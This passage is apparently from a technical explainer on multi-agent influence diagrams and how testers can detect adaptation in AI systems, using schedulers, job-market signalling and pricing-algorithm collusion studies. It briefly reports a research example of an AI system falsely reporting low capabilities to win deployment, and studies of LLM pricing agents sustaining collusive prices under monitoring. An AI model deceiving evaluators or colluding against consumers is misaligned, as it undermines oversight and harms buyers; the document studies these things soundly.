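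The firm's best policy also depends on the worker's rule. This is less obvious, since the firm sees the worker's education and its payoff depends on temperament, not education. If q is the probability that an applicant is hard-working, hiring brings the firm 3q − 2(1 − q) on average and rejecting brings −q, so it should hire when q is above 1/3. Suppose that half of all workers are hard-working. If everybody goes to university, a graduate is hard-working with probability 1/2, and the firm should hire. If only lazy workers go, the firm should reject every graduate. In the diagram, education is a common effect of temperament and the worker's rule, so observing it opens the path from that rule, through temperament, to the firm's payoff.

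The cycle disappears if the firm's payoff depends on education instead of temperament. Suppose the firm gets 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring a non-graduate, −1 for rejecting a graduate and 0 for rejecting a non-graduate. The firm can still infer something about temperament from the degree, but temperament no longer affects its payoff once it has seen the degree. This removes the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule, which breaks the cycle. The firm hires only graduates, whatever it believes about how workers choose, so both types of worker do best to go to university. Letting the software see temperament in the original game would also break the cycle, because the firm would have nothing left to infer.

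A tester can't find the cycles in a group just by listing which systems affect which others. An AI system that screens another system's output may depend on that system's policy, even if it sees every output, if it uses the output to judge something it can't see.

### Other assumptions about rationality

Koller and Milch's criterion assumes that each agent chooses well in every situation it could face, including situations that never come up. Hammond and colleagues generalise it to any rationality relation. A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of rules that the relation allows. For some relations the set never changes, as with an agent that always tosses a coin, so no arrows point to that agent's decision rule.

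Under plain best response, an agent only has to maximise its expected utility, averaged over the situations that actually arise. Hammond and colleagues show that a mechanism can then be relevant in a second way, by affecting what the agent is likely to observe. The full set of arrows in the original job-market game follows.

| Mechanism | Relevant to the worker's rule? | Relevant to the firm's rule? |
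|---|---|---|
| Share of hard workers | only under plain best response | yes |
| Worker's rule | – | yes |
| Firm's rule | yes | – |
| Worker's payoffs | yes | no |
| Firm's payoffs | no | yes |

The two assumptions disagree only on the top left entry. Suppose the firm hires every graduate and 70% of non-graduates. A degree then adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 to the worker's expected payoff, which is enough to make it worthwhile for a hard worker but not for a lazy one. The best rule is to go to university if hard-working and stay away if lazy. Workers know their own temperament before choosing, so the share of hard workers doesn't affect this rule and is not s-relevant. But if every worker is hard-working, the part of the rule for lazy workers is never used. A rule that would send lazy workers to university then has the same expected utility as one that would not, and plain best response allows both.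 Changing the share has enlarged the set of acceptable rules, which is enough for an arrow.

This matters in practice for trained systems because they learn mostly from the situations they meet. A policy trained where lazy workers never appear may do anything when one does. If a tester changes how common a situation is and the policy's behavior there then changes, it may be because the system previously had no reason to learn what to do in that situation.

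The entries marked "no" rule out only direct dependence, as with the actor and the critic. A change in the firm's payoffs may still affect the worker through the firm's rule, so the tester has to follow the paths in the graph to see how far a change could spread.

### Solving the graph backwards

If the relevance graph has no cycle, we can work out the agents' rules one at a time. We start with a rule that depends on no other, find the best choice there, hold it fixed, and move on to a rule that depends only on those already settled. In the poisoned tree example, we settle when Bob calls the doctor, then when Alice builds the patio, and finally whether she poisons the tree. The calculation doesn't follow the order of events, since the poisoning happens first.

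The scheduler example is easy to analyze once the second scheduler can see the first's choice, because the second's best rule is to copy it. The first therefore gets a payoff of a if it chooses A and 1 if it chooses B, so it chooses A when a = 2 and B when a = 0.5. After the slowdown, both move to B, as they would under a single controller.

When the graph has cycles, Koller and Milch group the decisions into blocks. Two decisions belong to the same block if each depends on the other, directly or through a chain of other decisions. The blocks can't form a cycle, so one can solve them in order, treating each as a small game. In their 2001 paper, they test this on an example in which a road is being built through empty land, and the owners on each side decide what to build as the road reaches them. Each owner sees what the neighbours immediately to the north have built but must guess what will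 be built across the road and to the south. Each block contains the decisions of two owners facing each other across the road. With only four owners, a standard method would have needed a table of about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries, whereas the block method solved a game with 34 owners in under an hour and a half.

A tester can use the blocks to decide which systems to test together. A system in a block of its own can be treated much like the mouse once the tester knows the rules it depends on, while systems that share a block have to adapt together. The algorithm finds only one equilibrium for each block before moving on. That is enough for someone who wants a solution, but a tester who wants every possible response has to repeat the later steps for each equilibrium of each block.

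### One agent with several decisions

Cycles can also arise among the decisions of a single agent. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) describes a movie star who chooses between two restaurants, hoping to avoid a robot that wants to eat wherever he does. A week later he has to choose again and would like to go back to the same place, but he has forgotten where he went. So the best rule for each night depends on the rule for the other.

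An agent has sufficient recall if the relevance graph among its own decision rules has no cycle. The forgetful star lacks it. Perfect recall, which means never forgetting one's past moves or observations, guarantees sufficient recall, but an agent can have sufficient recall without it. If every agent in a game has sufficient recall, the game has at least one Nash equilibrium in which the agents randomise separately at each decision. Otherwise there may be no such equilibrium, which is one way a group can have no stable joint policy. An equilibrium always exists if agents can instead draw a complete plan at random before the game begins, but they then need some way to keep to the same plan across decisions.

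Sufficient recall also matters when a tester examines rules one at a time, because without it the tester can miss an improvement that requires changing two rules together. The star knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, and the robot doesn't. If he picks at random on both nights, he gains nothing by using the sponsor to choose on just one night. If he used it on both nights, his choices would be consistent and the robot still couldn't predict them.

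The schedulers would be in the same position if they shared one reward variable instead of having one each. The mechanism-change test would then count them as a single agent with two decisions, neither of which observes the other. That agent would lack sufficient recall, and if both its decisions still chose server A after the slowdown, changing only one rule would not help. Calling the pair one agent doesn't by itself provide a way to change both rules together.

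### Cycles and the number of equilibria

A cycle in the relevance graph does not imply that a game has several equilibria, although the schedulers' game has both. On a single night, the star and the robot choose at the same time and each one's best choice depends on the other's rule, so their relevance graph has the same cycle as the schedulers'. But their game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both choose at random with equal probability, as in matching pennies. The graphs are the same because they leave out the payoffs, which determine how many equilibria there are.

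A game whose graph has no cycle can also have more than one equilibrium. In the scheduler example with a = 0.5, where the second scheduler sees the first's choice, working backwards gave one answer, both on B. But suppose the second scheduler's rule is to use A whatever it sees. The first then does best to choose A, and given that choice, the second can't gain by changing its rule. This is also a Nash equilibrium, although the second scheduler would be making a mistake if the first ever chose B. The s-relevance graph has no cycle because it is drawn on the assumption that agents don't make such mistakes, even in situations that never arise. Under plain best response, the graph regains the missing arrow and so has a cycle. Hammond and colleagues' example of two warehouse robots has an extra equilibrium of the same sort.

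Ties can have the same effect even among agents that choose well everywhere. In the job market where the firm cares only about education, raising its payoff for hiring a non-graduate from −2 to 0 makes it indifferent between hiring and rejecting non-graduates. If it hires them, workers have no reason to study, so they stay at home. If it rejects them, all workers go to university. Kenton and colleagues' fixed order for breaking ties would settle which of these happens, but a real firm may not have one.

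The number of equilibria also depends on what the agents can see, even if it affects no one's payoff. If both schedulers can read the same clock, "A in even minutes, B in odd ones" is another equilibrium, since neither gains by departing from it alone. A tester would be inclined to leave the clock out of the diagram. Milch and Koller show that, given sufficient recall, when their methods prune such observations, every equilibrium of the simpler game is also an equilibrium of the original. But pruning can lose equilibria, and in one of their examples it removes the one both players like best. In that example, the robot knows which restaurant has better food but only wants the star's company, and the star, who now cares only about the food, can see where the robot goes. Both do best if the robot picks the better restaurant and the star follows. But the robot would do equally well by choosing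 at random, as long as the star still followed, so the algorithm treats the robot's knowledge of the food as ignorable.

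## Choosing when the change is made and who knows of it

Suppose server A slows down overnight, after the engineers have frozen both schedulers' policies. The next morning both schedulers still send their jobs to A, and throughput has dropped from 2 to 0.5. A tester can't infer from this whether the schedulers are agents, because neither could have done anything else.

Hammond and colleagues call an intervention pre-policy if it comes before the agents choose their policies and they know about it, so they can adapt. They call it post-policy if it comes after the policies are fixed, when no agent can adapt to it. In a causal game, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable and a post-policy intervention changes an ordinary one.

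The tester can produce the same slowdown with either kind of change. If the tester lowers a in the mechanism variable for throughput, the change reaches the schedulers through the arrows from that variable to their two decision rules. The tester can also replace the distribution of throughput and leave its mechanism variable at a = 2. Less work then gets done, but this does not affect the decision rules, which depend only on mechanisms.

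To calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention, one changes the game and then solves it. For a post-policy intervention, one solves the original game first and keeps those policies when changing it. The policies of an agent, a thermostat and a rock therefore all stay the same under a post-policy intervention, so only a pre-policy intervention can reveal adaptation.

The tester needs to know whether a scheduler's rule changed, and new behavior isn't enough to show that, because a fixed rule can also produce it. For example, a scheduler might have a rule to try the other server whenever the previous day's throughput was below 1. After a secret slowdown, it would move to B under the same rule.

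Whether a change counts as pre-policy or post-policy depends on when the agents learn of it, which may not be when it happens. If engineers announce on Monday that server A will slow down on Friday, a scheduler that chooses its policy on Wednesday can take the slowdown into account. If A slowed down last month but the schedulers trained on older records, the change is post-policy for them even though it happened before they were trained.

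### The job market, changed secretly and openly

The job-market game shows how much the agents' knowledge can affect the answer. As before, a job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm should hire an applicant whose chance of being hard-working is above 1/3. If half of all workers are hard-working, Hammond and colleagues find three families of equilibria.

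| What workers do | What the firm does | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to university | Hires all non-graduates, and would hire a graduate with any probability q | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers go, and no lazy ones | Hires all graduates and 80% of non-graduates | 4 |
| Everybody goes | Hires all graduates, and would hire a non-graduate with any probability up to 0.6 | 3.5 |

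When nobody studies, a worker gets a job without a degree and has no reason to get one. The firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for graduates doesn't affect its payoff, and q can be anything from 0 to 1. When half of the hard workers study, exactly a third of the applicants without degrees are hard-working, so the firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting them. It hires 80% of them, so a degree is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, exactly what it costs a hard worker. When everybody studies, a lazy worker gets 3 and would get no more than 5 × 0.6 = 3 by not studying.

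Now suppose that somebody forces every worker to go to university and the firm doesn't know. This is a post-policy intervention, so the firm keeps the rule it had. University costs the average worker 1.5. In the two families where some workers already study, the firm hires every graduate, and the worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the family where nobody studied, the firm hires graduates with probability q, and the worker gets

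5q − 1.5.

Hammond and colleagues list two answers, −3/2 (at q = 0) and 7/2 (at q = 1), but every q in between also belongs to an equilibrium. Their definition takes one value from each rational outcome, so the answer is every number from −3/2 to 7/2. With q = 0.5, for example, the worker gets 1. Requiring the firm to respond sensibly to an unexpected graduate would not narrow the range, because if the firm thinks such a graduate has a 1/3 chance of being hard-working, it is indifferent and any q is sensible.

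The range is this wide because the secret change puts the firm in a situation it had never faced. A trained system's behavior may look erratic there even though its policy is unchanged.

If the firm knows that everybody has to go to university, it solves the altered game instead. Half of all graduates are now hard-working, so the firm hires graduates, and the only answer is 3.5.

The paper's example of a pre-policy intervention is a lottery that sends each worker to university with probability 1/2, with the firm's knowledge. A degree then doesn't indicate temperament, so the firm hires everybody. The worker gets 5 minus half of 1.5, or 4.25, on average. Comparing this payoff with those for forced university doesn't isolate the effect of the firm's knowledge, because the lottery is also a different change. A secret lottery would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't work out that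 case.

| | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody has to go to university | anything from −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery sends half of them | anything from 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

In both rows, telling the firm reduces a range to a single number, because the change takes away the worker's choice and leaves the firm with an ordinary decision problem. Public changes don't always have one answer. Slowing down server A leaves both schedulers with a choice, and each one's rule still depends on the other's. Even if both know about the slowdown, "both on A" and "both on B" are still equilibria.

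A tester who only reads records of past play gets different answers again. Seeing a worker at university rules out the equilibria in which nobody goes, so that worker's expected payoff is either 4 or 3.5. But workers don't choose by lottery in any of the equilibria, so records of equilibrium play can't show what a lottery does, and someone has to run one to find out.

### Changes that only some agents see

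Hammond and colleagues assume that an intervention is visible either to every agent or to none. In a real group, a notice may reach one system's prompt and not another's, or engineers may retrain one system and leave the rest alone. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to such cases. They build every intervention out of four primitive ones:

1. Change how an ordinary variable gets its value, for example by sending the first scheduler's jobs to B for a day.
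2. Change a mechanism variable, for example by lowering a.
3. Add an ordinary variable, such as a clock that both schedulers can read.
4. Remove an ordinary variable, such as that clock.

They prove that this list is sound and complete. Soundness means that each primitive turns a causal game and its rational outcomes into another valid set of outcomes. Completeness means that combining primitives can produce any intervention. The proof of completeness adds every variable of the new game, removes every variable of the old one, and then gives each decision the right rationality relation. The theorem therefore doesn't give a tester an efficient way to make a particular change.

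Their result about visibility is more useful here. Whatever each agent gets to see, a tester can arrange the primitive changes in stages so that every agent chooses its policy when the game matches what that agent sees. If two agents have conflicting information, the tester has to undo some changes between stages. To find the outcome, the tester solves the game at each stage, fixes the policies of the agents who will learn nothing more, makes the next changes, and solves again for the rest. If a stage has several equilibria, the published algorithm picks one at random, so a tester who wants the whole range of outcomes has to work through each equilibrium.

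Suppose that only the first scheduler learns that a has fallen to 0.5. We first solve the original game, and suppose the solution we find is "both on A". The second scheduler doesn't learn of the change, so its policy stays at A. The first now gets 0.5 from A and 0 from B, so it also stays on A. A pair that started on B stays there too. The news changes the first scheduler's policy only if the pair was randomising, with the second choosing A a third of the time. The first then expects 1/6 from A and 2/3 from B, so it always chooses B.

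A tester who told only one scheduler at a time could therefore get two null results from a pair that would have moved if both had known. The second scheduler may also learn of the change without being told. If it sees its own reward fall from 2 to 0.5 while both are on A, it can work out the new value of a.

Mishra and colleagues also use their framework to describe commitment, in which an agent binds itself to a policy before the game begins. In their example, a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

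| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The only equilibrium is top and left, which gives the leader a payoff of 2. If the leader publicly commits to bottom, the follower does best to choose right, and the leader gets 3. The leader can do better by committing to choosing top with probability 2/3. That makes the follower indifferent between left and right, and if it then chooses right, the leader gets about 3.67.

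All of this depends on the follower knowing. If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still expects top and chooses left, which gives the leader only 1. (The paper says 2, but its own payoffs give 1.)

The same thing can happen by accident in a test. If the tester fixes the first scheduler at B after the slowdown and lets the second find out, the second will move to B as well. The tester has in effect made a commitment on the first scheduler's behalf. The second scheduler's move shows that it responds to its partner, but not that the pair would have left A without the tester's intervention.

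### Agents with mistaken beliefs about the game

An agent that learns of a change also has to guess what the others have learned. Mishra and colleagues give an example with two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who would normally both defect and get −2 each. Alice hears that both will go free if both cooperate, but Bob doesn't. In the paper, Alice now sees mutual cooperation as a second equilibrium and chooses at random between cooperating and defecting. Bob still defects, and the expected total falls from −4 to −4.5, so the reward for cooperation leaves the pair worse off. But if Alice realised that Bob hadn't heard, she would expect him to defect and would defect too, since cooperating would give her −5.

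Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) model such beliefs explicitly in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. Their framework gives each agent its own picture of the game, beliefs about the other agents' pictures, and so on. The pictures need not be consistent with each other or with the truth.

In their running example, a human evaluates whether an AI system reports its capabilities honestly, and she can see for herself what they are. The system wants her to deploy it, but it wrongly believes that she is checking for dangerous capabilities, that she can see only its report, and that she will deploy it if it reports low capabilities. A highly capable system would therefore report low capabilities, and the human would see that the report was false and refuse to deploy it. This outcome is not an equilibrium of the real game, where the system would do better to be honest, or of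 the game the system imagines, where the human would deploy it.

The schedulers can end up in a similar position. Suppose the first learns of the slowdown and wrongly assumes that the second also knows and will move to B. The first moves to B, the second stays on A, and throughput drops to 0. Each did the best it could given its beliefs, but splitting up is not an equilibrium at a = 2 or at a = 0.5. A tester who assumed that both knew of the slowdown might conclude that the first scheduler is an agent and the second is not.

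Foxabbott and colleagues prove that games of this kind have Nash equilibria under standard conditions, but they consider these a poor guide to behavior because an agent in such an equilibrium may expect another agent to act irrationally. They propose instead working up from the bottom of a finite chain of beliefs, where an agent takes everyone else's policy as given and chooses its best response. That response replaces the beliefs about that agent one level up, and the calculation repeats until it reaches the real game.

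For the schedulers, this method gives a definite answer only because the modeller supplies it at the start. Each scheduler's best response is to copy its partner, so if the modeller assumes that the partner at the bottom of the chain chooses A, every level above it also chooses A, and the same holds for B. This is true for any positive value of a.

### Forced price cuts

A well-known experiment on pricing algorithms used a post-policy change. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors trained pairs of algorithms to set prices for two competing sellers. Both algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of each action in each situation. Here the situation was the previous period's two prices, and the action was one of 15 prices. The equilibrium price in the one-period game is about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The algorithms settled on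 prices well above 1.47.

Calvano and his co-authors then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. Its rival also cut its price, and both prices later returned to their earlier levels. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts.

Forcing a price in one period changes an ordinary variable. The rival's response shows what its existing rule does after a price cut, but it doesn't show whether the rival would learn a different rule in a different market.

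The pattern is easy to misread even as evidence about the existing rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment on 1,024 trained pairs with learning switched off. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of them, and both prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006. But when the experimenters forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same resting pattern, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. This makes it hard to interpret the return to high prices as the end of a punishment.

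Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated each algorithm's best response to its frozen partner. In all but one pair, at least one algorithm could have earned more by changing its policy, and the average gain available was 17.5%. So these pairs were not in equilibrium, although a single-period price cut usually wasn't profitable. A tester who predicted the effect of a post-policy change by solving the game would have started from the wrong policies, so it is safer to measure the policies that trained systems have.

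The 2026 study *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* looks only at runs that reached equilibrium, and reports a clearer pattern. The rival punished a forced price cut for one period. Both sellers then matched each other's price and raised it gradually until it was back at the old level.

Giving an algorithm a new partner is a different disturbance that shows the effect of learning. On a scale where 0 is the one-period equilibrium price and 1 is the monopoly price, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's original pairs averaged 0.67. When they matched frozen algorithms from different pairs, the average fell to 0.13. Calvano and his co-authors had made the same kind of swap while the algorithms were still learning. Profits also collapsed at first, but they partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The recovery is a sign of adaptation and could not have occurred with frozen policies.

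### The same experiments with language models

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) has since repeated these experiments with language models, forcing one seller to switch to the price that was best for it in the short run. The rival's price then fell by about half as much as the deviator's when the sellers were copies of Qwen3-32B, and by 1.3 times as much when they were Q-learning algorithms. Qwen3-32B responded in nearly the same way when its objective was short-sighted, which is hard to explain as punishment, since punishing a rival benefits the punisher only later. None of its answers mentioned a price war or retaliation.

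Even a seller that never punishes should respond somewhat to a rival's price cut, because the cut changes its own most profitable price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) estimates that, with the demand settings most of these studies use, a seller that only maximized its profit in each period would move its price about 6% as far as one that punished the cut forever. If the two products are different enough, no cut from the monopoly price raises short-run profit by even 10%. Forcing a cut is then pointless as a test, because sellers have little to gain from undercutting in the first place.

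What counts as a fixed policy is less clear for language-model pricing agents, because they read their past results and write notes to themselves. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes experiments with GPT-4 in which Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer returned a finished simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran it again. The agent set higher prices. Its weights were the same in both runs, so whether its policy changed depends on whether the notes are part of the policy or part of what the agent observes.

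Garra's own experiments, with DeepSeek-V3.1, tested announcing a change separately from making one. In one version, the prompt warned the agents that somebody was monitoring the market, but their profits were calculated as before. In another, a penalty reduced the profits of sellers who kept prices high, and nobody told the agents about it. With a prompt that had encouraged high prices, the average price on the same scale from 0 to 1 was 0.57 without either measure, 0.24 with the warning and 0.08 with the hidden penalty.

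The agents' notes contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, but they could still see their profits and adjust their prices in response. The penalty, though secret, was therefore not a post-policy change. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only seven runs, but a tester can't assume that agents will fail to adapt to a change just because nobody told them about it.

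### Telling which kind of change was made

To find out afterward whether a change was pre-policy or post-policy, a tester can start by comparing each system's decision rule before and after the change. The tester puts the system in the same set of situations both times and records how often it picks each action. For a Q-learning algorithm, the tester can compare all 225 rows of the table directly. If the rule is the same in every situation, any new behavior came from new situations. If the rule differs, the system could still learn when the change was made, but the controls described earlier are needed to show that it learned because of the change.

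For a language model, the tester has to decide beforehand whether the model's notes and history are part of the rule. If they are, the tester should let the model keep the notes it has written since the change. If they aren't, the tester should give the model identical notes in both sets of trials.

Saving a running system and continuing it in several copies gives a cleaner comparison, because the copies share the same history. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a small pilot of this kind with the model GPT-6-Luna. Three of its five simulated markets had settled on high prices by the time the experimenters copied them. With the same two sellers, prices stayed high in all 30 of the periods that followed, compared with 9 of 30 when a new agent replaced one seller and 1 of 30 when new agents replaced both.

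For the mechanism-change test, the tester could make the same change in two copies of the group and let the systems learn in only one of them. Any response that appears in both copies needed no adaptation. With the schedulers, the tester could usefully add copies in which neither, one or both receive the notice about server A. The tester should also record what else each scheduler can see, because the throughput figures may reveal the slowdown. If the schedulers keep learning from those figures, both will soon know about the slowdown even in the copy where neither received the notice.

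## Computing every joint response to the changed environment

Suppose both schedulers know that server A has slowed down and both can adapt. The tester must then work out every joint policy they could settle on, because in Hammond and colleagues' framework the answer to a causal question is a set of values, one for each rational outcome of the altered game.

"Both on A" and "both on B" are equilibria before and after the slowdown. In a third equilibrium, both schedulers randomise. A scheduler randomises only if A and B are equally good for it, which requires its partner to pick A with the threshold probability found earlier, 1/(1 + a). Each therefore picks A a third of the time when a = 2 and two thirds of the time when a = 0.5. There are no other equilibria, because if one scheduler always makes the same choice, its partner does strictly better by copying it.

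| Equilibrium | Throughput before (a = 2) | Throughput after (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both on A | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both on B | 1 | 1 |
| Both randomise | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When the schedulers randomise, they use A more often if it is worth less, because each scheduler's probability of using A has to keep the other indifferent. Once A is worth less, a scheduler stays indifferent only if its partner is more likely to use A. A tester who saw both probabilities rise from 1/3 to 2/3 might think that both schedulers had misunderstood the change, although both would be playing best responses.

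### Reporting a set of answers

The tester can report what is true in every equilibrium, what is true in at least one, and the lowest and highest values of a quantity across equilibria. After the slowdown, for example, throughput is at most 1 in every equilibrium, the pair uses only B in at least one, and throughput ranges from 1/3 to 1.

Before the slowdown, the bounds were 2/3 and 2, so both have fallen by half. But the slowdown need not reduce throughput for every pair. Throughput falls from 2 to 1 for a pair that moves from A to B, stays at 1 for a pair that remains on B, and rises from 2/3 to 1 for a pair that used to randomise and ends up on B.

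Three equilibria before the change and three after give nine possible combinations, and the joint policy stays the same in only two of them. The set contains no probabilities, so 7/9 is not the chance that the pair changes its policy. Hammond and colleagues allow a modeller to add a probability distribution over policies, but it has to come from another source, such as repeated training runs.

A tester who has seen the pair on A may want to know what that pair would have done if A had been slow. Hammond and colleagues discuss two principles for such questions. Under the simplicity principle, which they adopt, the modeller solves the altered game from scratch and ignores which equilibrium the agents were playing, so all three answers remain possible. Under the closest possible world principle, an agent keeps its old rule if the change does not alter which rules it can follow in rational outcomes.

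For the schedulers, the closest-world answer depends on whether the modeller counts the randomised equilibrium. If so, the set of equilibria has changed, because the probability in the randomised one has gone from 1/3 to 2/3, and the modeller has to solve the game again. If the modeller considers only definite choices, the set is {A, B} both before and after the change, so each scheduler keeps its rule and the pair stays on A. That result comes from a modelling convention, so it shouldn't be treated as a finding about the schedulers.

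The set also grows if the agents are only roughly rational. Rationality relations can describe agents that stop looking once they are within some small amount of the best available reward. Suppose both schedulers pick A with the same probability, and each accepts a reward up to 0.05 below the best available. After the slowdown, any probability below about 0.05 or above about 0.61 is acceptable. Training rarely finds an exact best response, so ranges like these probably describe real systems better than three isolated points do.

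### Empty threats and small mistakes

Game theorists often reduce the number of equilibria by placing stricter requirements on the agents' strategies. Hammond and colleagues adapt two such refinements to MAIDs and illustrate them with two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders and can move quickly or slowly. When it moves quickly, it breaks something a third of the time. Robot two maintains the warehouse. It sees how fast robot one moves, but not whether anything has broken, then decides whether to patrol. If it patrols, it repairs any damage, but half the time it gets in robot one's way and the order fails.

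Robot one gets 5 for a quick delivery and 2 for a slow one, minus 3 if it breaks something, and nothing if robot two obstructs it. Moving quickly therefore gives it an average of 5 − 3 × 1/3 = 4 without a patrol and 2 with one. Robot two gets 6 if everything ends up in good repair and loses 1 if it patrols. Each cell below lists robot one's expected payoff first.

| | Robot two patrols | Robot two doesn't patrol |
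|---|---|---|
| Robot one moves quickly | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Robot one moves slowly | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

Suppose robot two patrols whatever robot one does. Robot one then gets 2 for moving quickly and 1 for moving slowly, so it moves quickly, and patrolling is robot two's best response. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it depends on an empty threat. If robot one did move slowly, nothing would be broken, and robot two would get 5 for patrolling and 6 for not patrolling.

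Subgame perfection excludes such threats. A subgame is part of the game that we can solve without knowing the policies used elsewhere. A joint policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame that play could reach, including the whole game. Robot two faces one subgame after a quick move and another after a slow one, so it has to patrol in the first and not in the second.

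With the threat removed, robot one expects a payoff of 2 whether it moves quickly or slowly, so it can do either or choose at random with any probability. Robot two can see robot one's move, so the s-relevance graph for this game has no cycle, but there are still infinitely many subgame perfect equilibria.

Even when there are several equilibria, a tester may be able to determine one agent's expected payoff exactly but only find a range for another's. Robot one's expected payoff is 2 in every Nash equilibrium, with or without the threat, while robot two's can be anything from 5 to 6.

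The second refinement, trembling-hand perfection, accounts for agents occasionally making mistakes. The modeller gives every action a small minimum probability, finds an equilibrium of this perturbed game, and repeats this as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. A joint policy is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of such equilibria for at least one way of shrinking these probabilities.

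Suppose robot two forgets to patrol after a quick move with probability ε, and patrols by mistake after a slow move with probability ε′. Robot one then expects

2 + 2ε from moving quickly and 2 − ε′ from moving slowly.

One mistake raises robot one's payoff from moving quickly, and the other lowers its payoff from moving slowly. Robot one should therefore move quickly however rare the mistakes are, so the only equilibrium that survives is the one where it does. This equilibrium gives robot two its lowest equilibrium payoff and robot one no more than before.

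In normal operation, this equilibrium looks the same as the one with the empty threat. In both, robot one moves quickly and robot two patrols, so the tester never sees how robot two would respond to a slow move. To tell the two equilibria apart, the tester would have to force robot one to move slowly while keeping robot two's policy fixed.

Robot one's indifference also depends on the exact numbers. If robot two obstructed robot one 40% of the time, moving quickly would be worth 2.4 under patrol, and at 60% it would be worth 1.6. Either way, only one subgame perfect equilibrium would remain. A tester who suspects a tie like this can remove it by changing the environment slightly.

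### Why the schedulers keep all their equilibria

Neither refinement removes any of the schedulers' equilibria. Subgame perfection rules out none of them because each scheduler needs to know the other's rule, so no smaller part of the game contains only one of their two decisions.

Allowing for small mistakes doesn't eliminate any of the equilibria either. Suppose that after the slowdown both schedulers use A, but the second slips to B with probability ε. The first expects 0.5(1 − ε) from A and ε from B, so it should stay on A as long as ε is below 1/3. If both use B instead, the first should stay on B as long as the second slips to A less than two thirds of the time. The randomised equilibrium also remains, because both schedulers already use both actions.

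Trembles can make a difference when agents choose at the same time. In a game from the 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues, two governments each use an algorithm to decide whether to launch a cyberattack on the other. "Both attack" and "neither attacks" are both equilibria. Attacking is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side attacks. Even a tiny chance of a mistaken attack gives each side a reason to attack, so the peaceful equilibrium disappears. The schedulers differ because one that switches away from either server on its own takes a definite loss, which a small chance of error can't outweigh.

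### More subgames than the game tree

A sequential game is usually drawn as a tree, with a branch for every possible move and chance event. To form a subgame, we cut off a branch and keep everything below it. The cut is allowed only if it doesn't separate situations that a player can't tell apart. In the 2021 paper, two autonomous taxis choose between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, and the second taxi sees where the first has stopped. Each choice by the first taxi starts a subgame. The game has three equilibria in which neither taxi randomises, and only one of them is subgame perfect. The other two require the second taxi to plan a response that would be worse for it than the alternative if it had to carry it out. For example, it might plan to stop at the expensive hotel whatever the first taxi does, even though joining the first taxi there is worth 2 and going to the cheap one is worth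 3.

A MAID can have more subgames than the matching tree because the diagram shows which hidden facts make no difference. Hammond and colleagues define a part of a MAID as a candidate subgame if it includes every variable whose mechanism can matter to a decision inside it, and every variable on a directed path between two of its members. Each setting of the variables outside it then gives a separate subgame.

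In the version of the job market where the firm cares only about education, the diagram contains a smaller subgame that the tree lacks. The firm can't see whether a graduate is hard-working or lazy, so the two kinds of graduate can't be split into separate subgames in the tree. The firm's decision and payoff still form a subgame in the diagram, because temperament is irrelevant to that decision.

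With the payoffs given earlier for that version, in one equilibrium nobody goes to university and the firm rejects everybody. Studying would lower the worker's payoff by 1 or 2 and bring no job, and the firm is right to reject applicants without degrees. But the firm would also reject any graduate, for a payoff of −1, when hiring one would give it 3. This equilibrium still counts as subgame perfect in the tree, because the tree has no smaller subgames, but not in the MAID, where the firm's choice must be sensible for each level of education. Two testers who both report "all subgame perfect equilibria" could therefore list different sets for the same game.

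### Games with no equilibrium

Every game so far has had at least one equilibrium, but a game can have none if an agent lacks sufficient recall. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on matching pennies. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if their choices match and loses 1 to him if they don't. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. If his two choices differ, he forfeits and loses 1.

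Suppose Bob randomises separately at each decision, which is what a behavioral policy means. We can show in three steps that no equilibrium exists:

1. If Alice always made the same choice, Bob would submit and confirm the opposite, and Alice would then want to switch. So Alice has to randomise, which she will do only if heads and tails are equally good for her.
2. For that to hold, Bob must choose heads twice exactly as often as he chooses tails twice. If p and q are his probabilities of heads on the two occasions, then pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives p + q = 1.
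3. His choices then disagree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. When they agree, he breaks even on average, so he expects to lose at least 1/2. By making the same choice both times, he could expect to lose nothing.

So under every joint policy, at least one player has a reason to change. A tester who retrained the two players after the environment changed might well find new policies each time, so it is especially important here to also retrain them with nothing changed, as a control.

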